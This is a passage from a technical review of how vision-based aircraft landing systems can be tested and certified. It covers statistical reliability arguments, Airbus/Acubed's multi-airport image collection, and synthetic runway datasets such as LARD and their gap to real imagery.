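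Some work supports this more flexible view. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that a developer who could do so but only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

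Being needed only once per flight makes a landing system a little easier to test. Butler and Finelli show that the required test time falls sharply when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each test quickly. This doesn't help with a flight control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. For a landing system, one approach can count as one test, but a real approach takes about 90 seconds, plus the time to fly back to the start. Only simulated approaches could be much faster.

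### Adding evidence from before the test

The most developed reply is that a tester usually has some earlier evidence. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses that evidence as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. In the calculations so far, "95% confidence" meant that a system that missed the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. A Bayesian result instead gives a 95% probability that the system meets the target. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

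With few or no failures in the test, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and assessors can seldom justify a complete distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no real system could go. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least favourable result. After n clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than a required value p, for p above ε, is at least

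θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the target is one failure in ten million approaches and the engineering goal is ten times stricter. An assessor who is 50% sure beforehand that the system meets the goal needs about 33 million failure-free approaches to become 95% sure that it meets the target. One who starts out 90% sure needs 8.3 million, one who starts out 94% sure needs two million, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none. For targets this strict, almost all the confidence has to come from the assessor's prior belief, as Littlewood and Strigini concluded for a different example in 1993.

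A prior of 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems, developed and checked in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If n earlier products of a process all met their targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier landing systems, each with enough service to show that it met a target of this kind, and the W-shaped process does not yet have such a record.

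For moderate targets, the prior is more useful. With the same 90% confidence and a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches, the number of clean approaches needed falls from 30,000 to 8,300. At the pace of the Florida collection flights, that saves more than 3,000 hours of flying. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level.

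Some of the remaining evidence could come from service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues. An operator deploys a system in stages and at each stage claims only that it will probably run without failure for a limited period. Safe operation then supports a claim about a longer period and a wider deployment. A landing system could start as a display for pilots in daylight. If 1,000 light aircraft each made 200 landings a year with it, they would complete 300,000 approaches in a year and a half, at far more airports than any test team could visit. Someone would have to examine the recordings, because a pilot who is landing by eye may not notice that the display is wrong. The same fleet would take 150 years to reach 30 million approaches.

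### Adding a second channel

Designers can also use redundancy so that each component can be less reliable. If two independent channels each fail on one approach in 10,000, both fail together on one in 100 million. A team could test each channel on 30,000 approaches and multiply the results.

Butler and Finelli's main objection is that testing can't establish the independence either. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the versions share a weakness and really fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson suggests that such weaknesses are common. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far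 more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers never meet. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is probably a hard one, and another version is more likely to fail on it too. Two neural networks looking at the same glare or faded threshold markings are an example. A camera and a satellite-navigation receiver make a better pair, but they could still share a runway database. If an entry in it is wrong, both channels could go wrong on the same approach, the receiver's because of the coordinates and the camera's because of the runway width.

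A different arrangement partly avoids the need to measure joint failures. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article cites work by Littlewood and John Rushby on pairs in which the second channel is so simple that it may contain no faults. The probability that both channels fail is then at most the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second has a fault. If tests show that the network fails on at most one approach in 10,000, and reviewers are 99% sure that a simple monitor is flawless, the probability that both fail on an approach is at most one in a million. "Flawless" here must mean that the monitor catches every dangerous output. A monitor that compared only glide slope angles would not qualify, because it would miss the effect of a wrong runway width.

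### Adding simulated approaches

Computing power is no longer a major obstacle to testing on this scale. Thirty million approaches of 540 frames each come to about 16 billion images. If each machine rendered and processed ten images a second, 1,000 machines would finish in about 19 days. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is about the simulator and the software that decides whether each result was correct.

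Real flights can bound how often the simulator misses real failures. If a team flies n real approaches, recreates each one in the simulator and never finds a real failure that the simulator missed, the rule of three implies that such failures could still occur on up to 3/n of approaches. The true failure rate could therefore be as high as the simulated rate plus 3/n. After 3,000 real approaches, the team could claim a failure rate no lower than about one in 1,000, even if the system had succeeded on all 30 million simulated approaches.

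## Collection campaigns over many airports

Acubed, an Airbus unit in Silicon Valley, has collected landing images at far more airports than the 14 in Daedalean's data. It first flew mostly on the US West Coast, and it acknowledged in *The Next Phase of Data Collection* that its models were limited to that area's geometry and surroundings. In 2023, it sent a light aircraft with cameras to more than a hundred airports across the country.

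Paul Smith, Acubed's director of flight test, described the campaign in a talk to flight-test safety specialists, evidently in 2024. He said a driverless-car company can build up data for San Francisco, launch there, and start again in Dallas, but an airliner's landing system has to work worldwide from the start. Since nobody can photograph every runway in every condition, Acubed wanted to validate what Smith called a "statistical premise", that a subset of airports can represent all of them.

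Flying to a hundred airports provides the data to test this premise but doesn't confirm it. A team could train the same network on 20 airports, then on 40, 60 and 80, and measure its error each time at the same 20 airports kept out of training. If the error stopped falling well before 80, more airports of the same kind would add little. Neither Smith nor Acubed's posts about the campaign report results from such a test.

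### The plan and its figures

Smith's figures come from an automatic transcript that turns "Acubed" into "AQ", so they need checking. The plan was to visit a hundred airports in eight months, with at least four approaches at each. Smith says the team finished about a month early, in 81 flight days, despite an engine change halfway through. Acubed announced the expansion in May 2023, and AIN (2024) reported its completion in early January, which fits the eight months. AIN says the campaign took four months, but it may have counted only the time spent flying, since 81 days at five flight days a week is about 16 weeks.

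The number of approaches is also plausible. AIN reported more than five million images, or about 12,500 for each of 400 approaches. King Air Magazine's *Pioneering the Future of Aviation Safety* reported that by 2025 the totals had grown to more than 1,800 approaches and almost 23 million images at nearly 200 airports, or about 12,800 images per approach. Several cameras recording at once would explain why both ratios are so much higher than Daedalean's 540 images per approach.

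The lighting quotas are much less clear. In the transcript, Smith asks for "60 of them a day, 20 at night, and 20 at dusk" right after mentioning the four approaches at each airport.

| Possible meaning | Consequence | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages of all approaches | About 240 by day, 80 at night and 80 at dusk | Fits the other figures |
| Numbers of airports | Each airport flown in only one kind of light | Fits the total of 100 airports |
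| Numbers of approaches | 100 approaches in all | Contradicts four at each airport |
| Sixty approaches every day | 4,860 approaches in 81 days | More than twice the total reached by 2025 |

The figures are most likely percentages, but the second reading can't be ruled out. If Acubed flew at each airport in only one kind of light, every comparison between day and night would also be a comparison between different airports. The pace of the flights is some evidence that Acubed returned to many of the airports. It reports about ten airport visits a week in the west and up to 20 in the northeast, so visiting a hundred airports once each would have taken five to ten of the 16 weeks. Bad weather and long transfers could also explain the extra time.

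Even as percentages, the quotas can't apply exactly at each airport, because four approaches can't be split in those proportions. The quotas are also targets, and Smith says the team met its objectives but doesn't report how many approaches it flew in each kind of light.

### Instruments for judging errors later

The aircraft, a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron, carried forward-looking and oblique cameras. Acubed had first put a camera in the cockpit, but the curved plexiglass distorted the picture, so the company rebuilt the nose with a flat transparent plate in front of the cameras.

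A high-precision fibre-optic inertial unit recorded the aircraft's movements to establish where it really was. The accuracy of this record affects the labels as well as the measurement of the final error. In its earlier work, Airbus Acubed labelled images automatically by using the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to calculate where the runway's known coordinates should appear in the picture, so any error in the record becomes an error in the label. Attitude errors matter most at long range, and position errors matter most close in. From two kilometres away, an attitude error of 0.1 degrees shifts the calculated runway by 3.5 metres, while a position error of one metre shifts it by only 0.03 degrees. At 200 metres, the same position error shifts it by 0.29 degrees.

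A constant misalignment between the camera and the inertial unit is harder to detect because it would affect training and test labels alike, so the network would learn it and still score well. Drawing the calculated runway outline over a sample of images would reveal a large misalignment, but detecting a small one might require a separate survey of the aircraft.

**Light meters.** Sensors above and below the aircraft measured the ambient light, which Smith says was for comparison during night collection. Clock time is a poor substitute for these readings because light changes quickly around sunset. On a clear evening, the light on level ground falls from several hundred lux at sunset to about three lux half an hour later, so two approaches labelled "dusk" can differ in brightness by a factor of a hundred. With light readings, developers can plot error against brightness and find where performance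 starts to drop, which the Florida flights could not establish. The readings are less useful for studying glare, which depends on where the sun is relative to the camera.

A laser altimeter measured height close to the ground, where the Florida team's assumed GPS error of 10 metres was as much as a third of the aircraft's height. The altimeter measures the distance to whatever is directly below, so it gives the height above the runway only once the aircraft is over the runway. If the ground before the threshold is five metres lower than the runway, the reading is five metres too high until someone corrects it with a terrain map.

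### What the choice of airports allows

Acubed picked airports that the Airbus A320 serves. According to Smith, they were the top A320 airports and included every Class B airport, meaning those in the busiest US airspace. This choice makes sense for a company that wants its first product to work where most of its aircraft fly. *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems*, a 2025 slide presentation by Stoschek, Acubed's head of AI, estimates that 90% of aircraft operate at fewer than 10% of all airports.

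The choice supports claims about flights better than claims about airports. A system that worked at all hundred would cover a large share of US airline landings. But a hundred airports without a failure put a 3% upper limit on the share of airports where the system would fail only if the airports were chosen at random. Busy airports tend to have long, wide, well-maintained runways with good lighting, and a small regional airport may have none of these.

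Airbus (2026) wants to bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment, including remote airstrips. Most of the airports in the campaign have such equipment, which makes the results weaker evidence for that use. The campaign also stayed within one country, so it can't test the worldwide use that Smith describes, with other runway markings, landscapes and climates.

Practical decisions narrowed the sample further. Smith did not let crews stay in icing conditions, although the aircraft was approved for it, which must have reduced the number of approaches in winter cloud. At the busiest airports, crews sometimes flew at odd hours to avoid heavy traffic, so the images probably show emptier runways than an airline pilot would see. Crews also made repeated approaches with the landing gear deliberately up. Those approaches must have ended in a climb rather than a landing, which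 leaves fewer images from the last seconds before touchdown.

Within these limits, spreading the flights over many airports was efficient. If the correlation between approaches at the same airport is 0.2, then 400 approaches at a hundred airports give as much information as 250 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.5, they give as much as 160.

### Season, light and region

The team flew its day flights in summer, when days are long, and its night flights from autumn into winter. Smith explains that this gave the crews longer operating windows and kept their sleep regular. It also means that day and night differ in more than light. If the network's error is higher at night, the measured difference is

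effect of darkness + effect of season,

and the data can't separate the two. Bare trees, wet ground or winter haze could account for some of it. The two effects could also cancel out, so even equal scores by day and night would not show that darkness is harmless.

Region may also be linked to time of day. Smith says the work sped up as the team moved east, where airports are closer together. If the team flew most western airports early and by day, and most eastern ones later and at night, an apparent weakness at night could be a weakness in the east. Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* says the company had already flown at night at nearly all its local airports in California, so region and time of day are less closely linked in its full collection than in the 2023 campaign alone.

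The most serious gap is probably winter daylight. By day, the network relies on painted edges and markings, which snow can hide. At night, it can use the runway lights, as Acubed points out in the same post, so good results on winter nights are weak evidence that it can recognize a snowy runway at noon. Summer nights are missing too, but the runway looks much the same then as on other nights. Flying perhaps ten of the same airports on winter days and summer nights would do much to separate the effects of season from those of light.

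### The lost recordings

The team lost data twice "out of 120", by which Smith probably means flights or storage drives. In one case, a memory device with the recordings from Chicago's O'Hare and Midway airports disappeared. These were among the hardest airports to get permission and space to fly at. In the other case, the engineer on board had trouble with the recording system's controls at three in the morning.

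The loss rate was under 2%, but it matters because the losses were not random. They affected congested airports and flights in the middle of the night. Without Chicago, an average over the remaining airports would have been less informative about crowded city airports, where a landing system has to pick one runway out of several. In the transcript, Smith says that the team "unfortunately" got the Chicago data the second time around, which must be a mistake for "fortunately". The repeat flights restored the airports to the collection, but took place on another date and perhaps in different light. Comparisons between Chicago and other airports, or between seasons, therefore need the dates of the repeat flights, not those in the original plan.

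### What Airbus has published since

After the campaign, Acubed wrote that the research had validated its method and helped it reach level 3 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, which it equates with proof of concept, but it gave no error figures. Stoschek's 2025 slides include pages on "massive statistical testing" and failure analysis, but he labels the data on them as examples to illustrate the principle. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* describes a landing system that Acubed helped develop with Stanford University, and evaluates it on the public LARD images instead of the company's own.

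The first results on large collections of real images appeared in 2026. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million real images from an internal Airbus dataset, recorded by day and night from about six kilometres before the threshold through touchdown. Reference positions came from GPS with ground-based corrections (differential GPS), which the Florida flights lacked. The data may well include Acubed's flights, since one of the researchers works there and the examples come from US airports, but the paper doesn't name the source.

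Klushyn and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 5% for validation, 10% for testing and 5% for adjusting the reported uncertainties. They don't specify whether these are percentages of frames, approaches or airports. If they divided the data by frame, the good agreement they found between reported uncertainty and actual error in the image might not hold at a new airport. They report one case outside the training conditions, a foggy approach to Charlotte, in which the model failed on several frames.

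The clearest test design is in the November 2026 paper by Fritsch and colleagues, also at Airbus. They reserved whole airports for testing, citing geographic leakage.

| Set | Airports | Approaches | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95 | 230 | 6,730 |
| Validation | 10 | 40 | 712 |
| Test | 10 | 38 | 683 |

They too do not specify the origin of the data, describing it as a subset of a proprietary dataset, reduced for confidentiality. The subset contains only about 29 training images per approach, which avoids filling it with near-copies.

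Their most relevant result is the share of test images in which the network accurately located at least three runway features, the minimum for calculating a pose. With corners alone it managed this in 71.3% of images, mainly because the near corners are often out of view. With corners and lines together, the figure was 99.3%. A corner counts as accurate if its distance d from the true position satisfies

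d ≤ 0.035 × √(2 ln 2) × s ≈ 0.041s,

where s is the square root of the area of the runway's bounding box. For a box 100 pixels on each side, that allows an error of about four pixels. Three accurate features are not always enough, as Fritsch and colleagues point out. The two sidelines and the centreline, for example, look the same from anywhere along the approach path, so they can't fix the distance to the threshold.

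At 99.3%, about five of the 683 images failed, and only results broken down by approach would show whether those failures were scattered or consecutive. Fritsch and colleagues repeated most of their training runs three times and report how much the scores varied, but that variation reflects randomness in training, not the choice of airports. Even if the network had passed at all ten airports, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across airports of the same kind would be 26%.

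The design also includes no held-out approaches to the 95 training airports, so nobody can calculate how much worse the network does at an unseen airport than at a familiar one. Daedalean's validation sets made this comparison possible. Holding out some approaches to the training airports would need no new flights.

Airbus could also test at all 115 of its airports by leaving groups of them out of training in turn, as Daedalean could have done with its 14. A clean result at all 115 would lower the limit from 26% to 2.6%. This would test the training method rather than a single finished network, so the network installed in the aircraft would still need its own held-out airports.

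This work does not include a published landing test by Airbus on reserved airports. Fritsch and colleagues measured accuracy only in the image, and in June 2026 Airbus described its Vision Landing Application as still in research and far from certification. Its Optimate demonstrator, which grew out of the same line of projects, finished in October after 500 hours of tests of taxiing and other ground operations, according to Comoglio's *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (2026). Airbus has moved its main development work on these systems to Europe, where flights to local airports would be a natural test of networks trained on American airports.

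Other developers have published less about how they choose and divide their airports. According to *LARD 2.0*, research on complete landing systems typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describes the dataset's design or the operating domain in detail. Airbus's images are proprietary too, so outside researchers can't test their own networks on its ten reserved airports.

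## Public datasets and the step from synthetic to real images

Researchers without access to a company's flight recordings mostly train and test on synthetic images from flight simulators or virtual globes, programs that lay satellite photographs over a terrain model. The largest recent public dataset covers 260 airports, more than Acubed has photographed from the air, but all its images are synthetic. A good score on it predicts performance in an aircraft only if networks make similar errors on synthetic and real images.

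### Why open research relies on rendered images

Real approach images are hard to get. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *BARS* that collecting them takes an airline's cooperation. For *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted real images to compare with those from their simulator, but confidentiality limited their access to flight recordings. They collected about 80 YouTube videos, added the real images from the LARD dataset, and ended up with 475 usable frames.

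Rendered images are also much easier to label, because software can calculate where the runway's corners appear from the known position of the virtual camera. For *LARD 2.0*, rendering took 15 to 40 hours per image source on ordinary computers, and labelling took a few minutes. Acubed's flight campaign over a hundred airports took 81 flight days.

But rendered images lack much of what makes real ones difficult. Virtual globes can't simulate clouds or changing weather, and their satellite photographs can look distorted from a low angle. In some places, faults in the terrain data make the runway surface rise and fall every few tens of metres. Flight simulators can add weather and darkness, but their modelled runways may lack the tyre marks and repairs of the real surface.

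Virtual cameras also usually have fewer flaws than real ones. The cameras in Zhu and colleagues' simulator had almost no lens distortion. Renderers leave out dirt, vibration and exposure limits unless someone models them. In Florida, a limited exposure time made dusk look darker in the camera's images than it did to the pilots.

Most of these datasets contain separate images, not image sequences of an approach. *LARD 2.0*, for example, places the aircraft at 30 random positions for each runway. Separate images are enough to test a detector, but not a tracker or a filter, so they can't be used to measure how often a system would lose lock on the runway.

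### The first LARD dataset

Ducoffe and colleagues began by defining an approach cone, the set of positions and orientations from which an aircraft might see the runway while landing. The 2026 version changed most of the cone's limits.

| | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km before the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
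| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Heading relative to the runway | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30° at long range, narrowing to 10° |

Neither cone includes the eight-degree descent that Daedalean flew at Melbourne. The first also extends too far forward, because an aircraft 150 metres from the aiming point has already passed the threshold and the near corners of the runway are behind it. Ducoffe and colleagues require the whole runway to be visible, which rules out the last part of their cone.

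The 2023 training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all from Google Earth Studio. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, plus 103 frames from videos of real landings on 38 runways. These add up to 2,324, although the paper gives the total as 2,315. Ducoffe and colleagues asked for permission to use the videos and marked the runway corners by hand. They increased the number of labelled real frames to more than 1,800 in a later release.

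Most of these frames come from cockpit videos with no record of the camera's properties or the aircraft's position. Researchers can therefore check whether a network finds the runway in the picture, but not how far off its estimated pose is. The dataset gives the time left to landing as a rough substitute for distance.

Ducoffe and colleagues propose a task that tests how a network copes with the change from synthetic to real images when the runway stays the same. For five runways, the dataset has both synthetic training images and real test frames. Most tests also change the airports between training and testing, so the network has to cope with new places and a new kind of image at once. The 103 real frames average fewer than three per runway, so the original release probably had only about 14 for this task. The 2023 paper reports no results for it.

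### More airports and five image sources

*LARD 2.0*, by a French group that includes Airbus, Thales and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, started from the world's 300 busiest airports. The researchers dropped those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. They rendered the same aircraft positions in three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator).

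Thirty positions per runway in five sources should give about 147,000 images. The published set has about 110,000, with each source contributing between 18,000 (Bing Maps) and 26,000 (Flight Simulator). The researchers discarded the rest for reasons such as a position inside a hillside or runway markings that were missing or badly degraded. Real runways can also have badly worn markings, so removing these images may have made the test easier than real use would be.

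A runway's position differs slightly between the five sources, and an error of a few metres at a corner would make a label useless. For each source, the researchers therefore placed a virtual camera above every threshold, removed unsuitable pictures by hand, and located the threshold markings with a neural network they had trained on 500 hand-labelled images. They then calculated the corner coordinates for that source from the markings. The labels thus depend partly on another network's output and include any consistent error it makes.

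About half the airports are for training and half for testing, chosen at random according to deel-ai's project web page, *LARD dataset*. That leaves about 130 unseen airports, far more than the ten in Airbus's test on real images. If a network passed at all 130, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of airports where it would fail would be 2.3%. That limit would apply only to rendered images of busy airports with good satellite coverage. The test images are also public, so developers can tune their networks on them.

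### Runways near the edge of the cone

Most of the 260 airports have several runways, so the researchers had to decide which ones to label in each image. *LARD 2.0* labels a runway as inside the operating domain if the aircraft is within that runway's approach cone. A second label, "Extended ODD", covers positions where at least one value exceeds its normal limit but none exceeds twice its limit. A network should still be able to recognise these runways.

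When an aircraft flies straight towards one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart, with thresholds side by side, the labelling of the other runway depends on distance. More than 5.7 kilometres out, that runway is less than 3 degrees to the side and counts as inside the domain. Between 5.7 and 2.9 kilometres, it is in the extended band. Closer in, it has no label, so detecting it counts as a false alarm, even though the runway looks much the same on either side of each limit.

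Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which depends on the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a given minimum overlap, average precision summarises how many of the network's boxes are correct and how many runways it finds as the required confidence varies. The main score averages this over ten minimum overlaps from 50% to 95%. It ranges from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of runways detected.

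High overlaps are hard to reach for distant runways because they appear small in the image. If a predicted box is two pixels off both vertically and horizontally, the overlap is 96% for a box 200 pixels on each side, but only 68% for one of 20 pixels. Daedalean's software could tolerate such an error because it enlarged the box threefold before passing the image on. For such a system, the score at 50% overlap is more relevant than the average.

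To avoid penalising networks for detecting near-boundary runways, the researchers define an extended score. Let I be the runways inside the domain and J any selection of those in the extended band. Then

e-mAP = the highest mAP over all choices of J, with I and J together as the correct answers.

They compared a network trained to detect only runways inside the domain with one trained on runways both inside and outside it. The table gives the main score, with the score at 50% overlap in brackets.

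| Runways counted as correct answers | Trained on runways inside the domain | Trained on both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 53,610 inside the domain | 0.697 (0.967) | 0.627 (0.870) |
| Those plus 8,178 in the extended band | 0.650 (0.908) | 0.694 (0.967) |
| Best selection (e-mAP) | 0.688 (0.965) | 0.698 (0.969) |

Each network does best on the kind of labels it was trained on, so a different network leads in each of the first two rows. The second network found 95% of the runways in the extended band, compared with 57% for the first. Detecting more of these runways would help an aircraft that has drifted off its path, but would also give the tracker more parallel runways to choose from.

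An e-mAP score can't be lower than the ordinary score in the first row, because choosing no extra runways gives the ordinary score. Yet the first network's e-mAP is 0.688 and its ordinary score is 0.697. The software probably added every near-boundary runway the network had found instead of searching for the best selection. A correct search would give the first network at least 0.697, almost equal to the second network's published 0.698.

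### Holding out an image source

If a network is trained and tested on images from the same simulator, the grass, asphalt and lighting are familiar even when the airports are new. The network may have learned to recognise how that simulator renders a runway. Testing it on an image source left out of training checks for this, and the LARD 2.0 data suit such a test because all five sources show the same positions.

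*LARD 2.0* compares eleven networks of the same design. Five were trained on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. All eleven networks were tested on the reserved airports in every source.

| Training images | Average result over all sources | Results on particular sources |
|---|---|---|
| X-Plane only | Clearly the worst | Good on X-Plane, poor on every other source |
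| ArcGIS only or Bing Maps only | Between X-Plane and Google Earth | Good on each other, weaker on Google Earth and Flight Simulator |
| Flight Simulator only | Between X-Plane and Google Earth | – |
| Google Earth only | Best of the single sources | Better than the other single-source networks on most sources |
| Four sources | Close to the network trained on all five | Without Google Earth, slightly ahead of all five on Flight Simulator |
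| All five | Best | Best in nearly every comparison |

Google Earth probably did well because it combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings, so its images share features with both the flat globes and the simulators. The X-Plane result is a reason for caution about two other public datasets, BARS and RLD. Chen and colleagues made BARS from 10,256 X-Plane images of about 40 airports in varied weather and light. RLD, a dataset of full landing sequences, also comes mainly from X-Plane. Chen and colleagues point out that the FAA has certified X-Plane and that air forces use it for flight instruction, but being good enough to train pilots doesn't mean that its images affect a network the way real ones do.

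The advantage of using all five sources may come partly from having more images. Half of one source is roughly 9,000 to 13,000 training images, while half of the whole set is about 55,000. Training a network on 11,000 images drawn from all five would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

The good results from training on four sources also depend on how similar the sources are. A network trained without Bing Maps images may still have trained on ArcGIS images, which are nearly the same kind. Training on the three globes and testing on the two simulators, or the reverse, would be harder. It would also be a better test of how the network would perform in flight, because a real camera differs from all five sources.

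The researchers used only clear-weather, daylight images in all of these comparisons because some of the sources can't produce anything else. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the effect of lighting, and a network with a perfect score could still fail at dusk.

### The drop on real images

Reported results have often hidden any difference in performance between synthetic and real images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) trains on LARD's synthetic images and tests on a mix of 2,315 synthetic and real ones. If about 100 of those are real, as in the original release, a network could fail on every real image and still be right on 95% of the test set.

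*YOLO-RWY* (2024) tests a detector separately on synthetic and real images. The researchers trained it from scratch on LARD's synthetic images, scaled to 640 pixels, and tested it at that size and at twice that size. The real test frames number more than 1,800 and are divided into ordinary and difficult cases.

| Test images | Score at 640 pixels | Score at 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.760 | 0.785 |
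| Real, ordinary | 0.611 | 0.744 |
| Real, difficult | 0.413 | 0.517 |

Between synthetic and ordinary real images, the score dropped by 0.149 at the smaller image size but only 0.041 at the larger one. Much of the gap at the smaller size therefore came from shrinking the images, which leaves few pixels for a distant runway, and not from unrealistic rendering. The difficult cases scored much lower at both sizes, but further training that included real images raised their score at the smaller size from 0.413 to 0.579.

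The same experiments show that synthetic scores can lead developers to choose the wrong design. Using a module called AFPN in the network raised the synthetic score more than the alternative did but lowered the score on every set of real images. Altering the training images more heavily, at the setting the researchers chose, lowered the synthetic score from 0.754 to 0.749 but raised the score on difficult real images from 0.348 to 0.381. A team with only synthetic test images would have kept AFPN and rejected the heavier alteration. However, the researchers chose the amount of alteration by looking at the real test results, so their final real scores are probably a little too high.

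The best recent measurement comes from Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They had private Airbus images from flights in the United States and trained the same standard detector on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. The real training set had 1,000 daytime images from 19 airports. The synthetic set had 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, either all daytime or half daytime and half nighttime. They tested the detector on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime real images from eight airports that were in neither training set.

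| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Synthetic, day only | 0.590 | – |
| Synthetic, day and night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Real plus synthetic, day only | 0.653 | – |
| Real plus synthetic, day and night | 0.668 | 0.434 |

By day, training on 10,000 synthetic images worked about as well as training on 1,000 real ones, and combining them worked better than either. At night, a network trained only on real daytime images mostly failed, while synthetic night images raised the score to more than 0.43. Also training the network to represent real and synthetic runways similarly improved the scores from combined data only slightly, to 0.675 by day and 0.438 at night.

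These results support synthetic images for training more than for testing. Chigot and colleagues didn't report how the networks scored on synthetic images of the eight test airports, so we can't tell whether a synthetic test would have predicted the scores on real images. Their detector had already learned from ordinary photographs, which they suggest may explain why synthetic training worked so well. The labels on the real images came from GPS positions and contain some errors, which could have lowered every score. With only eight test airports, a difference as small as the one between 0.586 and 0.590 isn't meaningful.

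Training only on X-Plane images worked badly on other rendered images in *LARD 2.0* but fairly well on real ones in this study. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different detectors and different X-Plane images, but they leave open whether success on a held-out image source predicts success on real camera images. Anyone could test this without flying, because the eleven LARD 2.0 networks and the 1,800 real LARD frames are all public. If the networks ranked in the same order on the real frames as on the rendered ones, tests on held-out image sources would be much more credible.

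### How far a synthetic test can stand in for flight

Synthetic tests offer more control than real flights, and they cost less. In Zhu and colleagues' simulator, a user can change the weather or the sun while the aircraft flies exactly the same path, so any change in the error must come from the change in conditions. In the Florida flights, light and runway changed together. The simulator can also give the navigation software a wrong runway description while drawing the runway correctly. That would deliberately reproduce Daedalean's width error, at any size, with the true position known exactly.

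None of this shows that the simulated images are realistic enough. Zhu and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need matching pairs of real and simulated images. They sorted 469 real and 404 simulated images into coastal, desert, mountain and urban scenes, and used a general-purpose vision network to measure how similar the images were. A simulated image passed if it was closer to real images of its own category than to real images of at least two of the other three categories.

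In five selected runs, between 90% and 95% of the simulated images passed. But in four of those runs, only 20 of the 41 coastal images from the middle of the approach passed, about what random guessing would give. The test is also weak, because a simulated desert can look like a desert even when its runway edges are too sharp. Zhu and colleagues accept that simulated data don't replace validation on real flights.

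A more direct check is to run the same network on real approaches and on their recreations in the simulator. Quessy, Richardson and Hansen (2022) did part of this in *Vision based semantic runway segmentation from simulation with deep convolutional neural networks*. They trained a network in simulation and tested it on images taken from a real aircraft at the same location. Results from one location can't show whether a simulator is accurate elsewhere, but a larger study is possible because the LARD 2.0 generator accepts recorded flight paths and Airbus has recordings from many airports.

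Matching also reduces the number of flights needed. Suppose that the average error per approach has variance s² on both real and rendered images, and let r be the correlation between the two versions of the same approach. The difference between them then has variance

2s²(1 − r),

compared with 2s² for unrelated approaches. With r = 0.8, a team needs only a fifth as many approaches to measure the difference equally well. The value of r is informative in itself. If it were close to zero, the simulator might give the right average error but would not show which approaches are difficult.

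A good match between simulation and real flight applies only to the conditions the team has flown. Matched approaches in clear daylight would support synthetic tests only in clear daylight, where real images are easiest to collect. Simulation would be most useful in fog, snow and low sun, but a team would first have to fly in those conditions to show that the simulator reproduces them accurately.

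## Tests at the edges of the approach envelope and of lighting

Few everyday landings involve a steep descent or a low sun, so a test team has to seek these conditions out. Zhu and colleagues point out that a team can't freely create bad visual conditions and rare failures in flight, or repeat them systematically. Much of the work therefore takes place in simulators. The team first has to decide what the system should do in each condition, which depends on whether the condition falls inside or outside the operating domain.

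The system must work just inside each limit and decline outside it, by giving no guidance and telling the pilot or autopilot so. Either response is acceptable at the limit itself, because the aircraft may cross it several times in a few seconds and some limits are hard to measure. Visibility, for example, is always an estimate, whereas the sun's height can be calculated exactly from the time and place.

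| Place of the test | Example, using Daedalean's limits | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Descent at 7.5 degrees, or sun 6 degrees up | Accurate guidance over the whole intended stretch | Late, missing or wrong guidance |
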